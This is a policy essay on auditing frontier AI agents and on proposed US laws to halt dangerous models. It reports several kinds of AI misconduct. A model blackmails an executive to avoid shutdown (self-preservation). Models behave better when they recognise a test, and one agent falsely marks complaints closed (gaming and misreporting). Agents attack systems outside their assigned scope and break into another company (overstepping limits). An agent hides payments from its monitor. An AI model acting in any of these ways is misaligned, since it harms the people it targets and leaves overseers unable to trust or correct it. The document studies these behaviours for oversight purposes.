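*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. The score measures how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests of agents than tests of chatbots, which is a problem for anyone auditing agents.

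Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed email at a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that this was a test. The gap is very large, although the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so whatever made it suspicious may also have affected its choice.

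*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives better evidence about cause. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. An auditor shown only the fall to 0.4% would have overestimated how much the training had achieved. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones are probably at least as good at telling tests from real work.

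An audit can badly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, always behaves well in them, and misbehaves in 5% of the runs it thinks are real. If an auditor does 300 runs, only 30 could reveal misbehaviour. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 do, and the auditor would then report a rate below 1% for a model that misbehaves 5% of the time in actual use.

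Tests can still catch bad behaviour that is common. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an auditor who stopped after ten runs would almost certainly see at least one such attack from Astra, but would see none from Sol about half the time.

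Those percentages don't predict how often the released product would do this, because the public version has its safeguards on. They could also be too high or too low if the test looks like a simulation to the model. The model may behave better because someone seems to be watching, or worse because nothing in the simulation seems real.

Instead of staging tests, an auditor could examine a random sample of an agent's logs from ordinary use, when the model had no particular sign that it was being audited. The same arithmetic would apply, and the sample would show how the agent behaves in real work. These logs contain users' private data, however, and they exist only once people are using the agent. The method is therefore a good way to check deployed agents, but it can't help decide whether to release one.

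### Auditors who depend on their clients

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The engrossed text forbids either from holding a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. These rules prevent crude bribes, but a developer can still replace an auditor the next year for being too strict.

Besides its rules on fees, AB 1405 restricts job moves between auditors and the companies they audit. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit can't help audit it within 12 months of leaving the company, and no auditor may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

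Regulators could choose the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

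Frontier developers could pay for a fund like this through fees. New York already charges large developers for the cost of the office that administers its act, so it has a way to collect the money. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two competent auditors may disagree about an agent because they gave it different tasks. Very few organisations can do this work, and choosing auditors at random from a list of three won't make them much more independent.

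### What the developer lets an auditor see

Auditors also rely on the developer for most of their evidence. The Illinois text entitles them to all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, and the state's copy has the same redactions.

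Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help another agent escape. But the audited company makes the first decision about what to hide, and readers may be left with conclusions they can't check, as they were with METR's assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI's request that outside investigators focus on one week in July raises a similar problem, because several of the important warnings came in May and June.

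Legislators could require auditors to run some tests on a model and at a time that the developer doesn't choose. They could also give officials the full report in confidence, so that they could judge whether the redactions were necessary. California's requirement that auditors disclose gaps in their access would be easy to add, but under AB 1405 that report goes to the company. Illinois requires the company to publish the audit report, but the engrossed text doesn't specifically require the auditor to list what it couldn't see. If a state combined the two requirements, the public would at least know when an auditor had asked for logs and not received them.

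Employees can fill some of the remaining gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer in such a role who saw the agents' messages in May could have used either route without waiting for an annual audit. This protection doesn't extend to other employees, but California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report violations. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection of its own, and any auditors a developer hires voluntarily will have to rely more on what the company chooses to show them.

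## Proposals that let a government halt a model

Auditors and employees can reveal that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to stop it. In June 2026, US officials stopped two of Anthropic's models with export controls, which Congress designed for a different purpose. Members of Congress have since proposed laws specifically for halting models. The proposals differ mainly in how much danger officials would have to show and when a judge would get involved.

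### The June suspension

Anthropic's new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) attributes this to Commerce Department export controls that temporarily blocked access. In his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu says the reason was the models' advanced hacking ability.

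Export law normally keeps sensitive technology away from foreign buyers. It can also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of customers can't easily check each one's nationality, so a restriction aimed at foreigners may in practice shut a model down for everyone.

Lieu said the department had invoked the law "awkwardly", according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. Export law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before Americans lose access to it. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, but the law didn't guarantee that.

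### Two House bills

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, which covers audits and incident reports as well as emergency orders.

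| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the secretary must find | That a "covered incident" has happened | That a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Harm threshold | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but none if a model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring or escapes control | A risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage |
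| Which companies it covers | Those that offer others a system costing over $100 million in computing, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| What the secretary can order | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use |
| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time |
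| Highest fine for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with up to 10 years in prison for wilful defiance |

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would also require Homeland Security to consider a graduated scheme of responses. If an agent that pays invoices started hiding some payments from the software that monitors it, the department might first have the developer slow the agent down or disable its payment tool. If the problem continued, the developer could move customers to an earlier version and then shut down the new one. The department would have to consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital that depends on the model.

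The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Its examples are serious, such as disabling monitoring or obtaining the model's own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. Read literally, it could cover the city office's agent that marked every complaint as closed without fixing a pothole. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so it couldn't order a national shutdown in that case, but the bill sets a very low threshold for a first order.

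The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition of catastrophe as California's SB 53. It sets a high threshold for the harm but none for its probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage next month. Many people would call the expected loss of $20 million material, but an official might dismiss a 1% chance. The bill requires outside verifiers to weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its expected benefits. It doesn't require the secretary to do this before issuing an emergency order, so a very useful model gets no extra leeway.

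King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers to judge each developer's safety framework instead of setting detailed technical standards in the statute. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

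Anthropic has also drafted a law, which would allow a halt only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but a federal judge would have to order the halt.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a draft bill based on a "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)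 reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", so the draft's standard can't be compared with the thresholds in the other proposals.

### Whether an order was possible in July

OpenAI's agents took over shared software on 27 June, but this warning probably wouldn't have justified an order under the Kill Switch Act, because the Act covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI would also have had 15 days to report an incident, until 12 July, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

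By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company. Homeland Security could have argued that this conduct was no longer part of a test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have replied that the agents were still trying to pass the same test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this as an open question, and reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. On that reading, the department might have been able to justify an order about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but not about the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The sponsors could close both gaps by covering any system that a covered company runs, and any conduct that reaches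 a computer outside the test.

The FRONTIER Act applies to internal use, so it would have covered the research model. It is also more likely to get a warning to officials in time because, unlike the state laws, it makes any loss of control reportable, even if nobody is hurt. If the takeover qualified as a loss of control, a report would have been due to the Commerce Department by 30 June.

An order would still have been hard to justify then, because an official would have needed a lot of foresight to see a billion-dollar risk in the takeover of some internal software. The department's milder power under the bill to require an immediate outside assessment after an incident looks more useful here. An assessor might have found out how the agents were communicating before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

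On 20 July, the department could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might attack a bank or a hospital next. That argument might have justified a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. A final order would have been much harder to defend. OpenAI was already containing the agents, so the danger was probably no longer imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to prove a similar risk to a judge, and it would probably have failed on either date. The Senate's power to block a release wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. The duty of care might have helped if the commerce secretary had known about the tests, since the secretary could then have asked OpenAI to show that restarting them was reasonable.

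The FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents confidentially, so an engineer who saw the agents' messages could have told the department. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The bill also doesn't protect the engineer from being fired.

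### What defying an order would cost

The effect of a fine of $20 million a day depends on the company's revenue. The revenue figures reported for the largest developers are unaudited, so this example assumes $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The fine would take about 15% of that. For a company that only just meets the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million a year, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

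A large developer would also compare the fine with what it would lose by obeying. If the model earned more than $20 million a day after costs, or $7.3 billion a year, it would be cheaper to keep it running and pay. But the Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that ignored the court would face penalties much more severe than a fine.

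The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, but its prison sentences probably make it the stronger deterrent. Executives can treat a fine as a business cost, but few would risk ten years in prison for a product. A fine based on a percentage of revenue, like the EU's, would at least burden large and small companies equally.

### When a judge gets involved

American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases they can do so before hearing the other side. People who want officials to act alone argue that courts are too slow for an agent that can copy itself or attack hundreds of systems in an afternoon. But the long delay in July was the nine days OpenAI took to realise that its agents were responsible, and an extra day in court would have made little difference.

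If officials learn of an attack while it is happening, though, even a few hours may matter. Both House bills therefore let an order take effect before a court reviews it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

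The FRONTIER Act is stricter on officials in most respects but makes companies wait longer to go to court. A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A judge couldn't review whether the evidence supported the order until the secretary had issued a final one, although a company could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, that review might never happen. Anthropic's suspension lasted 19 days, well within that period.

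Congress could let an official halt a model for up to 72 hours and require a judge to approve anything longer. It could also require less evidence for orders that do less damage. Pausing an internal hacking test for three days delays a developer's research, while withdrawing a popular product also hurts its customers. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government must show a risk of the same size in both cases. A lower threshold for the short pause would have let officials act on a warning like the one in June.

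### Abuse of the power

A president who wants to punish a company could abuse the power to halt a model. The secretaries of commerce and homeland security both work for the president, and they would have room to interpret "imminent catastrophic risk". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the Kill Switch Act is more likely to be misused or to cause unforeseen problems than to stop cyber intrusions.

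Events in June showed that officials can already take a model out of service, so rejecting these bills wouldn't remove the danger. The FRONTIER Act would restrict those officials. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish it and notify Congress within three days. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

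Officials could get around this rule by describing a model's hacking ability as an ordinary security concern, short of a catastrophe, and using export controls as before. A judge could reject that description, since the rule applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting, but the company would first have to go to court. The Kill Switch Act has no such rule, so it would add a new power and leave the existing export-control power in place.

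Thierer also argues that regulation can create a false baseline of safety, where companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. This could happen with a safety certificate, which customers may mistake for a guarantee. It is less likely with a shutdown capability, since no customer would choose an agent just because its developer can turn it off. Reason also argues that years of approvals and paperwork have held back commercial drones in the United States. But those approvals come before anyone flies a drone, whereas an emergency order affects only a developer whose model has given officials a reason to act.

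He is less convincing about the break-in. He says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", but OpenAI had directed its agents to attack test machines, not Hugging Face.

### A company that drafts its own law

Anthropic has an obvious interest in who can halt its models, two of which have already been halted for 19 days. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urges senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. This argument applies to Anthropic's draft, though the letter doesn't single it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly called the chipmaker Nvidia proof that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

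Anthropic's threshold would also suit the company, because its models broke into three organisations during tests and nothing suggests that those break-ins risked $1 billion in damage. But the FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, and California's legislature used it before either proposal, so the number alone is poor evidence that Anthropic was serving its own interests. A civil liberties group might also ask for a judge to be required.

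Developers know things that legislators need to know, such as how long it takes to shut a model down safely. Congress can use that knowledge without letting the company choose the threshold for a halt order. For any draft a company proposes, Congress could check which past incidents, including the company's own, would have allowed an order. If none would have, the company should have to explain what would.

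Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. That is a good argument for giving the government the power to halt a model, but it doesn't settle how hard that power should be to use.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, other people can run copies, and an order to the developer won't stop those copies. The same is true if somebody has stolen the weights or an agent has copied them to another company's servers.

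Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against a model would also cover modified versions of it and later models trained substantially on its output, unless the secretary decided otherwise. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not stop an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights from using them. The Kill Switch Act focuses on companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu stresses the danger from "closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private.

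Critics can fairly conclude that a kill switch won't work on the models that are hardest to control, which is mainly a reason for officials to act before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights but let the developer offer the model through a monitored service. If the weights were already public, the government could turn to the data centres, because the largest models need expensive hardware that few individuals own. Neither bill gives the government a clear power to order a cloud company with no link to the developer to stop running a model. Congress could add that power, but it wouldn't help against copies abroad or on privately owned machines.

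### The race with China

The Trump administration argues that heavy restrictions could weaken the United States in its competition with China. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. In September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, disagreed, saying that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position against China.

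How far a halt would set a developer back depends on what it stops. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. A 45-day halt to all work on its best model could use up a quarter of that lead. If officials stopped only the release, or only one kind of internal test, research could continue and the developer would lose much less of its lead. The FRONTIER Act allows such narrow orders, and competition with China is a good reason to prefer them. It is a weaker reason to give the government no power to halt a model, since an American agent that attacked American banks would not help the country compete.

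The argument is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own conduct. By late July, the White House had restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments were growing wary of Washington's control over models used worldwide, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". A foreign hospital that fears a sudden shutdown may prefer a Chinese model with public weights, because it can keep running its own copy. A law with published criteria, time limits and access to a court might reassure that hospital more than the present arrangement, which lets officials act abruptly under a statute meant for exports.

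The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. In theory, the two governments could agree to halt comparable models on the same evidence, so that neither gained from the other's caution. Each would have to verify that the other had stopped, which is difficult because outsiders can observe little of a model running inside a guarded data centre.

The dialogue could more realistically be used to prevent an accident from becoming a diplomatic crisis. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, US officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and that the developer was stopping it. That assurance would be more believable if the officials had clear legal authority to make the developer stop, so even a government worried about China has a reason to want the power to halt a model.

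### The proposals after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Like Warner's bill, the two House bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

The Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. If it isn't, his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus should help him try again. The FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she hasn't released the full text, and it is unclear whether Obernolte will support it.

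The Senate negotiations had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Anthropic's draft can't become law unless a member of Congress introduces it.

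Any of these proposals would need some Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats would have to find four more. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Supporters might do better to attach a halting power to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, which some members of Congress already want to use for stricter controls on chip exports.
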